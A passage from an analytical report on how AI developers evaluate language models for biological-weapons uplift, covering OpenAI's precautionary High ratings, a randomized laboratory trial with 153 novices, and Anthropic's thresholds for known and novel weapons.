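Sonnet 4 scored above Anthropic's 50% limit on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled the ability out, but Anthropic judged from the evidence as a whole that the model did not need ASL-3. On a separate set of virology questions with images, the average expert scored 22.1%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten that, so this test could no longer support an inability argument about any of the three models.

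### OpenAI's precautionary rating

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

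The test scores alone would not have explained the change. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on virology questions with images, although even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score on them. It did better than its predecessors at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions but scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical know-how, it outscored at least 80% of the experts with doctorates, as the earlier models had. The clearest improvement came on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, chosen because OpenAI's o3 usually failed them. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

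OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that a series of improvements could take a model over the threshold even though each might look minor by itself. This reasoning addresses the danger of small steps, which Wallace and colleagues raised a few weeks later in the gpt-oss study. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating in August.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. This approach avoids the main weakness of inability arguments, because the developer no longer has to prove an upper limit on what a model can do to justify releasing it. OpenAI extended the approach to hacking in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported.

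However, "cannot rule out" gives little information about how dangerous a model is. It could describe a model just below the threshold, one far above it, or one whose position is unknown because the available tests are too easy. The developer also has to rely on its safeguards, which may block legitimate researchers and which anyone who steals the parameters can remove.

Anthropic still made an inability argument for Opus 4, but about a harm that takes more capability to cause. It was confident that the model could not substantially help state weapons programmes, an ability that would have required the next level of safeguards.

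### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests cannot establish how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, and few developers had published experiments with people. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers. That trial, by Anthropic, tested planning and involved no laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial that tested laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language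 models before learning which group they were in.

The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

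The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

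When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Having 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference, but far fewer people finished than expected. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, would have been only about 36% if the models had doubled the odds of success and 73% if they had tripled them.

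Partial progress is more informative, because many more people completed some of the steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a harmful one, but the estimated chance of some benefit was about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

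These results are more consistent with the models giving modest help than with their giving none. The participants also probably got less from the models than a determined attacker would, since some barely used them and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

The eight-week limit creates the same difficulty as a token limit. Someone who had not finished by the end of the eight weeks might have finished in week ten, and the AI group had generally got further by the end of the eight weeks.

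The results do not show large uplift either. Someone who saw only the models' scores on virology tests would not have predicted that just four of 77 people would finish. The trial also puts an upper limit on how much the models helped a defined group of people, which a benchmark cannot do. For a typical task, that limit is 2.62, slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. But the limit applies to novices using mid-2025 models for one task at a time, and small gains at each step of a long project could multiply.

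### Skill, materials and time

The trial supports the broader argument that a model can know a great deal about biology without making an attack much more likely. Most of the work is physical, and some of the skill it requires is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, some of which suppliers will not sell to just anyone. A mistake noticed late can waste months. If any of these obstacles stops the project, better advice will not help.

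Several findings fit this argument. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without AI models came to think the models would have helped more. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

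Repeated attempts are also less useful in biology than in hacking because feedback is slower. On a set of difficult questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, but its best answers out of 30 attempts averaged 0.81. Anthropic relied on the lower figure because an attacker could not tell which answers were right without testing them in a laboratory.

The trial also gives a reason to doubt part of the argument. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, and the researchers expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. It required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right pieces, and the models often got both the sequences and the materials wrong. Some of the failures therefore came from bad advice, which better models could correct. Anthropic reports that experts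 generally consider tacit knowledge important, but that some think it may be overstated as a barrier.

Models have improved a good deal since the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026 on the virology questions where experts average 22%. The trial showed that a higher test score need not mean more help in the laboratory, but an upper limit measured with models from mid-2025 does not apply to their successors.

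People with more skill may also gain more than novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected it to especially benefit graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, because they already have the judgement that the model lacks. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 was more useful to people with more expertise. If so, the novices in the trial were less able than others to turn a model's knowledge into results. The trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist who wants to work outside their speciality.

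Anthropic ran a planning exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of six biologists with doctorates worked with an expert in using language models. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

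Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams and all of them had the model, so there is no measure of the specialists' advantage without it. The teams also produced only plans. In a separate exercise on catastrophic attacks, five teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but less for acquiring and producing what they would need, and every plan had critical gaps. These later trials support the claim that skilled people benefit from the models, but they did not test the laboratory obstacles.

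Another objection is that skill, materials and time limit the attacker, not the model. If a developer relies on these limits to argue that a model is safe, the argument can fail even if the model hasn't changed. The attacker might recruit someone with laboratory training or gain access to equipment that automates the work, or a supplier might stop checking its customers.

The obstacles are still real, and a safety case can include them if the developer states which attackers it covers and keeps checking that the obstacles remain. But the developer would then be arguing that the model adds little risk under present conditions, and that argument would be much weaker for a state laboratory that already has the staff, equipment and time.

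### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

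Anthropic no longer tries to show that its models are unable to help make known weapons. In June it said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and that it would classify Mythos 5 as passing unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could in principle supply such evidence, but it would need to test the current model with many more participants.

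Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, though it called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. Its main reasons were that the model rarely produced ideas that expert reviewers considered new and that its strategic judgement was poor. The model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued with the plan anyway. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it does not know whether they would work.

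A model can fall short of CB-2 and still be dangerous. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It therefore added filters to the version it released to the public, Claude Fable 5, and limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. It also warned that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered abilities, for instance by stealing the model's parameters.

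Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not reach CB-2, according to an outside review by MCNAIR. MCNAIR noted that this decision depends heavily on exercises that require a lot of work from human experts. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, a genetic sequence design task, dates from May 2026. By June, Mythos 5 already performed about as well on it as the best of the 57 people who had taken it.
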